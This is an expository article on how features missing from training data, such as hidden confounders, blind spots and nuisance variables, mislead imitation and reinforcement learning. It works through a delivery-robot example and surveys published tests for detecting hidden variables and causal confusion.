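# Detecting and bounding the effect of features missing from a training environment

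## What a training environment can leave out

Systems that learn to make decisions learn from a substitute for the world in which they will later act. A robot practises in a simulator, software that recommends treatments learns from records of what physicians prescribed, and a chatbot learns in part from people's ratings of its answers. No simulator, log or set of ratings contains every variable that matters in the real setting. A missing feature is a variable that affects the right action or the true quality of the result, but that the training data lacked or held constant. Developers usually test a system on held-out data, meaning examples from the same source that they kept back during training. A system can do well on that test and still do badly in use because of a missing feature. Statisticians, roboticists and machine-learning researchers have developed ways to detect this problem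 and to correct for it or limit the harm.

Developers usually train a policy, a rule that maps what an agent observes to an action, but sometimes they train a reward model, which scores how good a behaviour or an answer is. They typically fit a reward model to human comparisons of pairs and then train a policy to score highly on it, so an omission in the reward model carries over to the policy. The most direct way to train a policy is behavioural cloning, in which the developer records what an expert saw and did, then trains a model to predict the expert's action from the observation. Reinforcement learning instead adjusts a policy according to the rewards that follow actions, either through trial and error or from a log of somebody else's actions.

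Most of this work describes the setting as a Markov decision process. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026) gives the standard definition, in which the process has a set of states, a set of actions, a probability T(s, x, s′) that action x in state s leads to state s′, and an immediate reward R(s, x). The Markov property requires that what happens next depend on the past only through the current state and action. A shop manager who looks at today's stock, decides whether to reorder and collects a profit is in such a process if stock is all that matters. If an unrecorded factor also matters, a developer can often still fit such a process to the shop's log, but the fitted probabilities then describe the shop under its old manager and may be wrong for anyone who orders differently.

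### A robot in a corridor

A hypothetical delivery robot can cross a corridor fast or slowly. At first human operators drive it by remote control, and a log records the speed they chose and whether the delivery succeeded, but not whether the floor was wet. The floor is wet on 20% of runs. The operators can see the floor, and they drive fast on 90% of dry runs and 10% of wet ones. Fast driving succeeds 95% of the time on a dry floor but only 10% of the time on a wet one, where the robot skids. Slow driving succeeds 80% of the time on either.

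In a log of 1,000 runs, 800 are on dry floors and 200 are on wet floors. Of the dry runs, 720 are fast, and 684 of those succeed. Of the wet runs, 20 are fast, and 2 of those succeed. In total, 740 runs (74%) are fast, and 686 of those (92.7%) succeed. Slow runs succeed 80% of the time. An engineer with only the log would conclude that fast driving is better by almost 13 percentage points and would set the robot to always drive fast. The robot would then meet a wet floor on 20% of its fast runs, compared with 2.7% (20 of 740) of the operators' fast runs. Its success rate would be 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 10% = 78%, which is worse than always driving slowly.

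Behavioural cloning does not help the engineer. The log contains nothing that predicts the operators' speed, so the most faithful clone drives fast on a random 74% of runs. It succeeds 0.74 × 78% + 0.26 × 80% = 78.5% of the time. The operators succeeded on 686 fast runs and 208 slow ones, or 89.4%. The clone does almost 11 points worse because it matches how often the operators drove fast but not when they did.

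| Driving rule | Success rate calculated from the log | True success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Always fast | 92.7% | 78% |
| Always slow | 80% | 80% |
| The operators | 89.4% | 89.4% |
| Clone: fast at random on 74% of runs | 89.4% | 78.5% |

The last row is perhaps the most troubling. Calculated from the log, the clone should do exactly as well as the people it copies. Bareinboim and colleagues give a starker case, based on drone footage of motorway traffic. A driver decides whether to accelerate by watching the tail light of the car in front, which the footage does not capture. In their simplified model, the car in front slows down half the time and the driver always responds correctly, for a reward of α. The clone accelerates at random and earns 0.5α.

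### Observing an action and choosing it

The engineer wrongly assumed that what was true of runs on which operators chose to drive fast was true of driving fast in general. A causal diagram shows the difference. It has a point for each variable and an arrow from each variable to those it helps determine. In the corridor, arrows run from wetness to speed, from wetness to success and from speed to success. An intervention sets a variable directly, so its usual causes no longer determine it. On the diagram, this deletes the arrows into that variable and leaves the rest.

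*Causal Machine Learning* (Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues, 2022) explains the point with a lawn sprinkler. The time of year affects both how long the sprinkler runs and how much it rains, and water from either makes the pavement slippery. Selecting the days on which the sprinkler happened to run for ten minutes therefore also selects certain seasons and their rainfall, while turning it on for ten minutes regardless of season does not. The probability of slippery pavement is written p(slippery | sprinkler) when someone only observes the sprinkler, and p(slippery | do(sprinkler)) when someone sets it. In the corridor, P(success | fast) is 92.7% and P(success | do(fast)) is 78%.

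Wetness is a hidden confounder, a missing feature that influenced both the recorded actions and the outcomes. (With a reward model, the human labels take the place of the actions.) *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (Shao, 2026) uses the standard commercial example of airline tickets. Holiday demand raises both prices and sales, so a program that learns from sales records without that context may conclude that tickets sell better at higher prices. The resulting error can be almost arbitrarily large. Bareinboim and colleagues describe a clinic whose physicians give one treatment to the oldest fifth of patients and another to everyone else, while privacy rules keep ages out of the data. In their model, only younger patients recover. The data therefore contain no recoveries under the treatment given to the oldest patients, yet that treatment is the better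 of the two and would cure 40% of patients if everybody took it.

The estimate from the corridor log could be corrected using the propensity of each action, which is the probability that the recorded decision-maker took it in a given situation. The operators' propensity to drive fast was 0.9 on dry floors and 0.1 on wet ones. A standard correction divides each recorded outcome by the propensity of the action taken, so that choices the decision-maker rarely made count for more. Successful fast runs on dry floors made up 68.4% of all runs, and successful fast runs on wet floors made up 0.2%. The corrected estimate is 68.4%/0.9 + 0.2%/0.1 = 78%, which is the true success rate if every run is fast. But this calculation requires knowing which floors were wet, and the log doesn't record that. From the log alone, the engineer can estimate only the overall propensity to drive fast, 0.74, and 68.6%/0.74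 gives 92.7% again.

So the correction assumes that no hidden variable affects both action and outcome, an assumption usually called "no unmeasured confounding". Behavioural cloning depends on it too. Bareinboim and colleagues prove that a clone matches the expert's expected reward if the assumption holds and the clone's inputs include every recorded variable the expert acted on. The corridor clone fails because wetness was relevant but not recorded.

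### Three cases that call for different methods

Sometimes, as in the corridor, the expert saw a variable that the learner did not. This is common when people operate robots remotely. *Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality* (Maniformer Real-World Manipulation Team, 2026) studied policies that had to choose which arm to use. Operators can base that choice on cues outside the robot's recorded camera views. Policies trained without the deciding cue picked the correct arm 50% of the time, no better than chance. When the demonstrations included the search for the cue, so that the cameras recorded it, accuracy rose to 100%.

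Another remedy can be to give the expert less information. In *Learning Coordinated Visuomotor Box-Pushing from Solo Demonstrations* (2026), researchers restricted operators to the live picture from the robot's own camera. Every policy tested with these operators' demonstrations did substantially better than its counterpart trained on demonstrations by better-informed operators, even though an operator with a narrower view may drive less well. The quality of a demonstration seems to depend on the policy that learns from it. *What Novice Operators See Changes What the Policy Learns* (2026) reports a mug-placing task in which one novice group's demonstrations gave the worst results of any novice group's when the policy observed a three-dimensional scan of the scene, and the best when it observed key points on the hand and the object.

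Reward models have the same problem. If a reward model receives only the corridor robot's speed and arrival time, its input leaves out the puddle, which a person comparing two videos of the robot can see.

It also matters whether the expert saw the missing variable. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska, 2025) returns to the example of airline pricing. The experts who set profit margins know the seasonal patterns, but the data omits them. Fluctuating operating costs also affect the actual prices, and the experts don't know these costs when they set the margin. Both look like hidden confounders to the imitator, but it should try to recover the seasonal patterns, because the expert was right to respond to them, and filter out the costs, which are noise in the record of what the expert intended. *Scalable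 Causal Imitation Learning* (2026) shows the difference between what the expert and the imitator observe by drawing a separate causal diagram for each. For example, a simulated body's torso orientation is an ordinary input in the expert's diagram but an unobserved common cause in the imitator's, because the imitator cannot see it.

An agent can sometimes infer a missing feature from earlier events in the same run. For example, a robot that feels its wheels slip in the first metre can infer that the floor is probably slippery. *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* (Swamy, 2022) found that imitators that practised in the environment could use their history to identify what the expert had known. Imitators that learned only from recorded demonstrations did worse with access to history on several control tasks, because they treated their own early mistakes as though the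 expert had made them.

A different problem arises when a variable matters in deployment but was absent or constant in training. Suppose the engineer discards the log and trains the robot in a simulator whose floor is always dry. Fast driving succeeds 95% of the time there, and that figure is correct for dry floors. No confounder distorts it, because the robot tried both speeds itself. But the data include no wet runs, so reweighting them cannot show how the robot would perform on a wet floor. The corridor now contains a blind spot, a state in which the robot's chosen action is unacceptable in at least one real situation that looks the same to it. Real robots face similar problems. *Closing the Reality Gap* (2026), which covers robot hands that grasp by force, lists materials, shapes, masses and frictions unlike any in the simulator among the main causes of failure, and notes that this can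 happen even after training with randomised physical properties.

A training environment can leave something out of its reward as well as its physics. *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents* (2026) treats gaps in the reward as separate from errors in what the agent perceives, what its actions do and how the world responds. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, gives the example of a simulator that rewards a robot for inserting a part to the right depth when the part would not hold in a real fixture. The missing information has to come from outside the training environment, for instance from an expert who watches the policy at work and corrects it.

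In the remaining case, the variable is present in the data but merely correlates with the right action. Such an input is called a nuisance variable. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a car whose dashboard light comes on whenever the driver brakes. A clone that sees the dashboard can learn to brake when the light is on, which predicts the human driver's braking very well but is useless on the road. Causal confusion is a policy's reliance on nuisance variables instead of the true causes of the expert's actions. The corridor robot could make the same mistake if its log included a lamp that lights up whenever the robot is moving slowly. Unlike in the other two cases, the developer can change the variable directly, by switching the lamp by hand and checking whether the robot's choice of speed changes with it.

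### Why held-out data cannot reveal the error

Suppose the engineer sets aside a fifth of the corridor log before fitting anything. About 74% of the held-out runs are fast, as the clone predicts, and about 92.7% of the fast ones succeed, as the success model predicts. Both models pass because the held-out runs also came from operators who could see the floor and avoided driving fast on a wet one. The check measures how well a model describes the operators' runs, but the engineer wants to know what happens when somebody else picks the speed.

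More data of the same kind makes matters worse in one respect, because it increases confidence in a wrong estimate. The standard error of the success rate for fast driving is about 1 percentage point with 1,000 runs and about 0.1 points with 100,000, but the estimate converges to 92.7% when the true rate is 78%.

A different corridor could produce the same log. Suppose that in this second corridor the floor makes no difference, each run has a 92.7% chance of success if driven fast and an 80% chance if driven slowly, and operators choose at random to drive fast 74% of the time. If runs are independent of one another, the log will have the same proportions of speeds and outcomes as the real one. Yet always driving fast is the best policy in the second corridor and a poor one in the first. The engineer therefore cannot tell from speed and success alone which corridor the robot is in. Bareinboim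 and colleagues prove a general version of this result for Markov decision processes. For any environment whose causal diagram allows this sort of hidden confounding, another environment with the same diagram produces the same observed transitions and rewards, but actions have different effects in it.

If a simulator has only dry floors, its held-out episodes are dry too, so they can't show how a policy handles a wet floor. With nuisance variables, the correlation that misled the model in training also holds in the held-out demonstrations, so relying on it improves the score. De Haan and colleagues reproduce an example from Wang and co-workers, who trained two policies for simulated driving that were identical except that only one had access to the car's recent path. The policy with the history predicted held-out demonstrations better (a perplexity of 0.834 against 0.989, where lower is better)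 but drove worse. In the simulator, it covered little more than half the distance that the other policy did and collided about twice as often, though the number of collisions varied widely.

This also happens outside driving and imitation. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) describes a method for training several models that are similarly accurate on familiar data but behave differently on unfamiliar data. The number of such models one can find measures how much the training data leave undetermined about behaviour on unfamiliar data. The paper concludes that validation on familiar data can't reliably identify which model to choose without further assumptions.

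However, poor results in deployment do not prove that a feature is missing, because cloned policies also fail when small errors accumulate. An early mistake takes the robot into a state that no demonstration covered, where its next action is likely to be worse. *Physical AI* cites a bound by Ross and Bagnell under which a clone that errs with probability ε on the expert's states can incur an extra cost of order T²ε over T steps, if each step costs at most 1. With a 1% error rate and 100 steps, that is of order 100, the maximum possible for the run. Demonstrations from the states that the robot actually reaches would help with this kind of failure, but the corridor robot would still have no information about whether the floor was wet.

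A developer who suspects a missing feature needs more than the score on held-out data. The developer can sensibly start with detection, by looking for traces of a hidden variable in the records, changing the policy's inputs, or asking experts to correct the policy. The next step is to check whether the data and a set of defensible assumptions determine a single value for the quantity of interest, a property called identification. If they do, the developer can correct the estimate. If not, the developer can still bound the harm through sensitivity analysis, which computes how far the conclusion could move if a hidden confounder of a stated strength existed.

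## Testing recorded data for signs of a hidden variable

Speed and success alone were not enough to determine whether the corridor had a hidden confounder. Most tests for hidden variables therefore use information that the corridor log lacked, either the order of events over time or a comparison between sites. A few tests need only a single unordered log, but they rely on additional assumptions instead.

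### Why the past becomes informative

*An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) illustrates the Markov property with an agent on a grid. From one cell, the agent moves to the three open neighbouring cells with probabilities 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1, whatever route it took to get there. If the route changed those probabilities, the agent's position alone would not fully describe its state.

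Suppose the corridor robot drives slowly and records after each metre whether its wheels slipped. They slip on 60% of metres when the floor is wet and on 10% when it is dry. The floor stays the same for the whole run, and 20% of runs are wet. A robot that has slipped on both of the last two metres is on a wet floor with probability 90%, so it has a 55% chance of slipping on the next metre. A robot that slipped on the last metre but not the one before is on a wet floor with probability 40%, so its chance is 30%. Both robots have the same current reading, but the earlier reading changes the forecast. If the log included wetness, the chance would be 60% on a wet floor and 10% on a dry one, regardless of earlier slips.

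Shi, Wan and colleagues (2020) give the general argument with a causal diagram in *Does the Markov Decision Process Fit the Data*. A hidden state that persists affects both the previous observation and the next one. This path from past to future bypasses the current observation, so knowing that observation does not block it. Knowing a longer run of observations doesn't block it either, since in principle each extra reading refines the estimate of the hidden state.

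The argument depends on faithfulness, the assumption that effects do not happen to cancel exactly. It also depends on the hidden variable persisting. If wetness varied independently from one metre to the next, earlier slips would not help predict later ones, and the readings would satisfy the Markov property even though the log omits wetness.

### Testing for the Markov property

One test for a hidden variable checks whether including the past improves predictions of the next state from the current one. Flexible machine-learning models can mislead this test because they make systematic errors, which can look like a dependence on the past. Shi and colleagues designed their Forward-Backward Learning test to reduce this problem. A forward model predicts the next state from the current state and action, and a backward model predicts the previous state and action from the current ones. If the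 process is Markov, the errors of the two models are unrelated, so their product averages zero. The average is still zero if only one of the models is right.

Multiplying raw errors would reveal only simple linear relationships. The test instead predicts sine and cosine waves of the states, at randomly drawn frequencies, which together can capture any difference between two distributions. With X for a state and action together, the product is

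(exp(iμ·S at time t+q+1) − φ(μ | X at time t+q)) × (exp(iν·X at time t−1) − ψ(ν | X at time t)),

where S is the state, μ and ν are the frequencies, q sets the gap in time, and φ and ψ are the forward and backward predictions. Shi and colleagues used 100 random pairs of frequencies and gaps from 0 to 8 steps, and always computed errors on trajectories that the models had not trained on. The test statistic is the largest of the averages after scaling. A simulation then gives the threshold that a truly Markov process would exceed only, say, 5% of the time.

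A developer can repeat the test, including more past observations in the state each time, and stop when the test no longer rejects the Markov property. Shi and colleagues did this with eight weeks of data from six people with type 1 diabetes. The state included hourly blood glucose, carbohydrates and exercise, and the action was the insulin dose. For windows of one to four hours, the p-values (the probability of a result at least as extreme if the process were Markov) were 0, 0, 0.001 and 0.068. With a threshold of 0.01, the procedure stopped at four hours. Of the ten window lengths they tried, four hours also gave the policy with the highest estimated value, −52.57, compared with −90.82 for one hour. But these estimates come from the same kind of records, so a confounder that biased the records would bias the estimates too. The choice of four hours also depends on the threshold, because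 the test would have rejected that window at a threshold of 0.1.

If every window fails, Shi and colleagues conclude that part of the state is hidden. They checked this on a game in which a tiger waits behind one of two doors and a player who listens for it hears it on the correct side 70% of the time. With 50 to 200 recorded games and the false-alarm rate set at 10%, the test rejected the Markov property in well over half of the simulations in almost every setting. When they added the tiger's true position to the state, the rejection rate fell to about 10%.

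The test's guarantee assumes that the recorded actions depended only on the current recorded state. This is a problem if the developer suspects that the expert was responding to something else. For example, an operator who slows down because of a puddle he passed a minute ago violates this assumption even if the robot's physics is Markov, so the false-alarm rate may differ from the stated one.

### The Markov Violation Score

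Forward-Backward Learning gives a yes-or-no answer. Mysore (2026), in *Prediction-Based Markov Violation Scores for Detecting Non-Markovian Observations in Reinforcement Learning*, proposes a score from 0 to 1 for how much the past matters. The calculation has two stages:

1. A random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, predicts the next observation from the current observation and action. Subtracting its prediction from the true value leaves a residual. Each residual comes from trees that did not train on that data point.
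2. Two ridge regressions, which are linear models with a penalty on large coefficients, try to predict the residuals. One receives only the current observation and action. The other also receives the two previous observations and actions. Both train on the first 70% of the data, and the remaining 30% supplies their errors.

The score is the fraction by which history reduces the mean squared error. If the error is 0.50 without history and 0.40 with it, the score is 0.2. Negative values count as zero, and the final score is the average over the components of the observation. The forest is there to remove complicated patterns that need no memory, such as the swing of a pendulum, which a linear model alone might mistake for an effect of history.

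Mysore tested the score on six simulated control tasks with three reinforcement-learning algorithms. One algorithm does not run on two of the tasks, which leaves 16 task-algorithm pairs. Mysore ran each pair with ten random seeds at each of six noise settings, for 960 runs in total. The observation noise served as the hidden variable. Each error in an observation included a fraction α of the previous error, with α between 0 and 0.9, and the score should rise with α if it works.

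The score rose as the violation grew in 7 of the 16 pairs. The highest rank correlation between α and the score was 0.78, on HalfCheetah, a running robot with 17 numbers in each observation. In 8 pairs the score fell as the violation grew, with a correlation as low as −0.76 on the pendulum task, and one pair showed no clear trend. Mysore attributes the reversals to the random forest. When each observation contains few numbers and the policy's movements are regular, the forest can learn the noise pattern along with the physics, which removes the signal the second stage needs from the residuals. Observation size can't be the whole explanation, though, because the score worked on CartPole, a pole-balancing task with only four numbers per observation, and reversed for one algorithm on Walker2d, which has 17.

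A low score is therefore hard to interpret on a new task, where the developer doesn't know which way the score moves. The score also has no known false-alarm rate. The violations can matter a great deal. When policies trained with the noise present, 13 of the 16 pairs earned significantly less reward at α = 0.9 than at α = 0. Some of that loss probably comes from the noise being larger, since its long-run variance at α = 0.9 is about 5.3 times its variance at α = 0.

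The score worked better in an experiment that removed part of the state. CartPole normally reports the cart's position, the pole's angle, and the velocity of each. Mysore set the velocities to zero and trained one policy on the current observation alone and another that also received the previous two. The score was 0.00 with full observations and 0.42 without velocities, correctly indicating that history would help. Without velocities, the policy with history earned 500, the same as with full observations, while the policy without history earned 43.

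This was a favourable case, because two successive positions determine a velocity almost exactly. The score also depended on which policy generated the data. It was 0.42 for data from a trained policy and 0.002 for data from a policy acting at random, although the same velocities were missing from both.

### Comparing several sites

If wetness varies independently from run to run, a log of corridor runs has no memory for these methods to find. A second site can help. Suppose another building has the same kind of robot and operators with the same habits, but 50% of its runs are on a wet floor. The operators there drive fast on 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 10% = 50% of runs. Of all runs, 42.75% are successful fast runs on a dry floor and 0.5% are successful fast runs on a wet one, so 43.25%/50% = 86.5% of fast runs succeed. Compared with the first building, the operators choose fast driving less often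 and it works less well when they do. Two further sites would continue the pattern:

| Runs on a wet floor (not recorded) | Runs driven fast | Success when driven fast | True success if all runs were fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 74% | 92.7% | 78% |
| 35% | 62% | 90.2% | 65.3% |
| 50% | 50% | 86.5% | 52.5% |
| 80% | 26% | 68.8% | 27% |

An engineer sees only the two middle columns, which move together because wetness affects both. Without a hidden confounder, there would usually be no reason for them to move together. Some sites might have bolder operators and others better floors, but the bolder operators would not systematically be at the sites with better floors. This is the assumption of independent causal mechanisms: how people choose actions and how outcomes follow from actions vary separately from site to site.

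Karlsson and Krijthe (2022), in *Detecting Hidden Confounding In Observational Data Using Multiple Environments*, turned the idea into a test on pairs of records from the same site. Suppose we pick one of the first two buildings (20% and 50% wet) at random and draw two runs from it, and the first run was fast. The first run succeeded with probability 90.8% if the second was also fast, and 89.2% if the second was slow. The second run had no effect on the first, but its speed is evidence about how wet the building is. Over many sites with independent mechanisms, such a link appears only if there is a hidden confounder.

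With only two sites, a link between boldness and floor quality can easily appear by accident, because any two buildings that differ in both will show either a positive or a negative link. Karlsson and Krijthe note that the number of environments is in effect the sample size of their test, so 100,000 runs from two buildings give only two data points about how buildings vary. They gained some power by repeating the test on fresh pairs of records and combining the results, but detection still depended heavily on the number of environments.

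Karlsson and Krijthe's later test, from *Falsification of Unconfoundedness by Testing Independence of Causal Mechanisms* (2025), does not use pairs. At each site, it fits one model that predicts the action from the recorded variables and another that predicts the outcome from those variables and the action. It then measures how strongly the coefficients of the two models vary together across sites, and repeats the measurement after shuffling which action model goes with which outcome model for comparison. The test cannot detect a hidden variable with only two sites, because shuffling can only reverse the sign of each covariance and the test uses their overall size. The simulations that checked which changes make detection possible had 250 sites with 1,000 records each.

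The test also requires either the way people choose actions or the distribution of the hidden variable to differ between sites. If every building has the same share of wet runs and operators with the same habits, the test cannot detect the hidden variable, however much the outcomes vary for other reasons.

A simpler method is to check whether the same action in the same recorded circumstances succeeds equally often at every site. The corridor sites would fail this check, but so would two sites with different floor coverings and no hidden confounder. In one set of simulations by Karlsson and Krijthe, outcomes differed between sites for similarly harmless reasons. A version of the simple check raised a false alarm 81% of the time, compared with 5% for their own test. The simple check is more convincing when one site assigned actions at random.

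Their test can also give false alarms. If a manager whose building has a worn floor tells all the operators to slow down, speed and success will fall together even if no hidden variable distinguishes one run from another within the building. A rejection therefore means that there is a hidden confounder or that the mechanisms are not independent, but the test doesn't show which. The models must also have the right form. When the true relationships were cubic and the fitted models were linear, the test rejected in 62% of simulations without a hidden confounder and 60% of those with one, so it didn't separate the two cases. With cubic models, the figures were 0% and 100%.

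In *Detecting and Measuring Confounding Using Causal Mechanism Shifts*, Reddy and Balasubramanian (2024) try to detect confounding and measure its strength. In their example, a hidden variable Z has an average μ that differs between contexts. The recorded variables are X₁ = αZ + noise and X₂ = βX₁ + γZ + noise. Their averages are αμ and (αβ + γ)μ, so both change when μ does. The averages can also change together when Z has no direct effect on X₂ (γ = 0), because X₁ causes X₂. Reddy and Balasubramanian therefore use only contexts in which the mechanisms of both variables appear to have changed, and assume that such changes are rare enough not to coincide by chance.

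In simulations with 10 to 25 contexts, their three measures found between 72% and 100% of the confounded pairs of variables, but 17% to 36% of the pairs they flagged were not confounded. Increasing the data from 100 to 500 records per context barely changed the share of wrong flags. These measures need fewer contexts than the tests above, but they are better for choosing which pairs to investigate first than for approving a dataset for use.

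Few robotics developers have data from a hundred buildings. The corridor engineer could instead treat each day as a site, since rainy days bring more wet runs. But the assumption of independent mechanisms would then have to hold across days, and it would fail if, for example, the experienced operators worked on the days when the floor was freshly polished.

### Testing a single site

*Detecting Unobserved Confounders* (Chen, Mao and colleagues, 2026) proposes a test for one dataset from one environment. The test predicts the outcome from the action and the recorded variables with kernel regression, which fits curved relationships as a sum of many simple functions, or features, each multiplied by a coefficient. It fits the regression twice, first treating all records alike and then weighting each record by the squared size of its inputs, so that extreme cases count for more. If the model is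 right and the remaining noise is unrelated to the inputs, both fits should converge on the same coefficients. A hidden confounder can make the noise depend on the inputs, in which case the weighting changes the coefficients. The test rejects the hypothesis of no hidden confounder if any coefficient differs between the fits by more than chance allows, after a correction for the number of coefficients.

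Without a second site, the test relies on assumptions. The hidden variable must add to the outcome without changing the effect of the action, the noise must be independent of the inputs, and the inputs must not follow a normal distribution. The chosen features must also be able to represent the true relationship between inputs and outcome.

The last assumption affects both false alarms and missed confounders. If the features cannot represent the true relationship, the two fits may differ even when there is no confounder. But if the features are flexible enough to represent the distorted relationship that confounding produces, the two fits will agree even when there is one. In the corridor, the only input is speed, which has two values, so any adequate model learns the success rate at each speed. Both fits give 92.7% for fast and 80% for slow, whatever the weights, so the test does not detect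 the confounder. The corridor also violates the first assumption, because a wet floor ruins fast runs and leaves slow ones unaffected.

Chen and colleagues tested the method on records of twin births in the United States, with a simulated treatment and outcome and three variables hidden from the test. It detected the confounding more than 95% of the time once its strength reached 1 on their scale, and raised no false alarms when the strength was zero. However, they repeated each setting only 30 times by default, so the true false-alarm rate could still be almost 10%. Their simulation also met the method's requirements that the hidden effect be additive and the noise be independent of the inputs. The test does not estimate how strong the confounding is.

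The method is probably most useful where engineers already know the form of the relationship, for instance from physics. Otherwise a rejection may only mean that the model has the wrong form, which is worth knowing but is a different problem from a hidden variable.

### What a passed test leaves open

Some hidden variables cannot be detected by any of these tests. One that never varied, like wetness in the always-dry simulator, leaves no sign in the data. A variable that changes independently at every step can confound every decision and leave no trace in later observations, so the Markov tests miss it. Comparing sites might still reveal it, unless it is equally common everywhere and people respond to it in the same way. In a single log, confounding that the chosen features can absorb goes unnoticed.

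A test can also fail to reject by chance when a confounder is present. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 50% chance of a hidden confounder, and runs a test that detects such confounders 60% of the time and raises false alarms 5% of the time. If the test does not reject, the probability of a confounder falls to about 30%. With a 95% detection rate, it would fall to 5%. The developer therefore needs to know the detection rate to interpret the result. That rate depends on the number of sites, the strength of the confounder and how many other variables the test adjusts for.

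A failure to reject in Karlsson and Krijthe's 2022 test rules out a hidden confounder, at best, only with unlimited data and if the test's other assumptions hold. They argue that it can only mean there is no hidden confounder, because dependent mechanisms can cause false alarms but not missed detections. But in their experiments with the twin births, the test detected hidden confounders less often as it adjusted for more of the known ones. Chen and colleagues' algorithm also reports a failure to reject as support for the hypothesis of no confounder, without a detection rate to show how strong that support is.

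A developer can roughly estimate the detection rate by removing a recorded variable that is known to affect both actions and outcomes, then running the test again. If the test misses that variable, its failure to detect unrecorded ones is little evidence that none exist.

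## Changing the inputs to see what an imitating policy relies on

The tests in the last section look in a log for signs of a variable that nobody recorded. Once a developer has trained a policy, a more direct experiment becomes possible, which is to change one input, hold the others fixed and see whether the action changes. Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues (2025), in *GABRIL*, define what a policy must do to pass. They divide the factors behind an observation o into those a good decision requires, s, and everything else, t. A policy π is robust if

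P(π(o) | do(s, t)) = P(π(o) | do(s, t′))

for every s, t and t′. In words, setting the irrelevant factors to different values leaves its actions unchanged.

One such test is to switch the corridor robot's lamp by hand while the floor stays dry. If the robot slows down, the policy fails the test.

### The brake light and the previous action

De Haan and colleagues used such interventions to address the puzzle of why cloned policies sometimes get worse when they receive more information. In the brake-light example, a clone trained on images with the dashboard covered drives well, even though it receives less information.

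Their causal diagram shows where the misleading correlation comes from. The observation at time t has components X₁ to Xₙ. Some of these cause the expert's action Aₜ, and the rest are nuisance variables. The previous observation and action, Zₜ = [Xₜ₋₁, Aₜ₋₁], affect the components of the current observation. For example, if a pedestrian stepped into the road a moment ago, the driver braked, which turned on the light. The pedestrian is still there, so the driver is still braking while the light is on. When the clone drives, its own actions replace the expert's in Zₜ, and the correlation can disappear. De Haan and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, a policy can predict the expert's action under interventions on the observation only if it has the right set of causes.

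They tested the idea on five simulated tasks: MountainCar, in which a car must rock back and forth to get out of a valley; Hopper, a one-legged robot; and the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. For each task they trained one clone on the ordinary input and another on an input that also contained the previous action. In the Atari games, they printed the previous action on the screen as a small number. The clones that saw the previous action needed many more demonstrations to do as well as the others, or never did. In Pong, the clone that saw the number predicted held-out demonstrations better than the other clone but scored fewer points.

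The researchers added the nuisance variable to all five tasks themselves. As an example where nobody had added one, they used driving results from Wang and co-workers, in which access to the car's recent path improved predictions but worsened driving. The distance driven fell from 268.95 to 144.92, and the average number of interventions rose from 1.30 to 2.94. These results don't establish the cause, because a car's recent path contains both useful information and traces of past actions, and the comparison doesn't separate their effects.

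### Searching over subsets of inputs

A policy with n inputs has 2ⁿ possible sets of causes, which is more than a billion for 30 inputs. De Haan and colleagues avoid training a network for each set by training a single network that can work with any of them:

1. For each training example, draw a random list G of n zeros and ones. Multiply each input by its entry in G, which blanks out the inputs marked zero. Give the network G as well, so that it can tell a blanked input from one whose value happens to be zero, and train it to predict the expert's action.
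2. After training, choose a list G, run the network with it and record a score.
3. Fit a linear regression of the scores on the lists, which gives each input a weight. Draw the next list with probability proportional to exp(w·G), where w holds the weights, so that inputs that seem to help appear more often.
4. Repeat, then keep the most probable list.

The developer can obtain the score by letting the policy act for a whole episode and adding up its rewards, or by asking an expert. In the second method, the developer collects states that the policies reach, picks those where policies using different subsets of inputs disagree most, asks the expert what to do there, and scores each subset by how well it predicts the answers.

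In the corridor, the inputs are wetness, the lamp and the battery level, which form eight possible subsets. Episodes in which the policy uses the lamp would tend to earn less, so the regression would give the lamp a negative weight. Wetness would get a positive weight and the battery level a weight near zero. Because the regression is linear, an input's weight doesn't depend on which other inputs the policy receives, so the regression could undervalue two inputs that help only in combination.

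On MountainCar and Hopper, the search by episode rewards identified the true causes and closed most of the gap to the clone without the extra input within tens of episodes. Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which trains a policy in the environment until a second network cannot distinguish its behaviour from the expert's, needed about 1,500 episodes to do as well on Hopper. On the Atari games Pong and UpNDown, the search matched a clone trained without the printed number, and on Enduro it improved on the misled clone.

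The method requires disentangled inputs, meaning each input describes one thing. Pixels do not meet this requirement, so for the games the researchers first trained a network to compress each image into 30 or 50 numbers that were as independent as possible. This compression reduced performance somewhat. The researchers also tested the requirement by rotating MountainCar's three inputs so that each became a mixture of all three. The reward after the search fell from −137 to −145 with episode rewards and from −140 to −165 with expert queries.

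Expert queries worked less well overall. On MountainCar and Hopper, they did better with far fewer queries than DAgger, a standard method in which an expert labels the states a policy reaches. DAgger needed hundreds of queries on MountainCar and tens of thousands on Hopper to earn similar rewards. But expert queries were ineffective on the Atari games. De Haan and colleagues suggest agreement with the expert is an imperfect proxy for reward. That seems plausible for a game like Pong, where a policy can agree with the expert on nearly every frame and still miss the ball.

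Episode rewards are also limited because they measure performance only in the environment that produced them. In a simulator whose floor is always dry, policies with and without the wetness input would earn the same reward, so the search would have no basis for keeping that input.

### Copycats, starting states and gaze

Later work concentrated on the most common nuisance variable, the previous action. Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* that every experiment by de Haan and colleagues had added this action to the input. A policy can often infer it from two successive observations. In their example, a driver waits at a red light and sets off when it turns green. A policy that repeats the driver's last action is right at every moment except when the light changes, but if it were driving, it would never set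 off.

Wen and colleagues trained clones on pairs of successive observations in six simulated robot tasks, then measured how well a separate model could predict each action from the previous nine. The clones were more predictable than the experts in all six tasks. On Hopper, the mean squared error was 0.0011 for the clone and 0.0086 for the expert. On a simulated humanoid, it was 0.018 for the clone and 0.69 for the expert. The more predictable a clone was relative to its expert, the less reward it tended to earn, and some clones in a running task never started to move. A developer can compare a clone's predictability with its expert's without changing any inputs.

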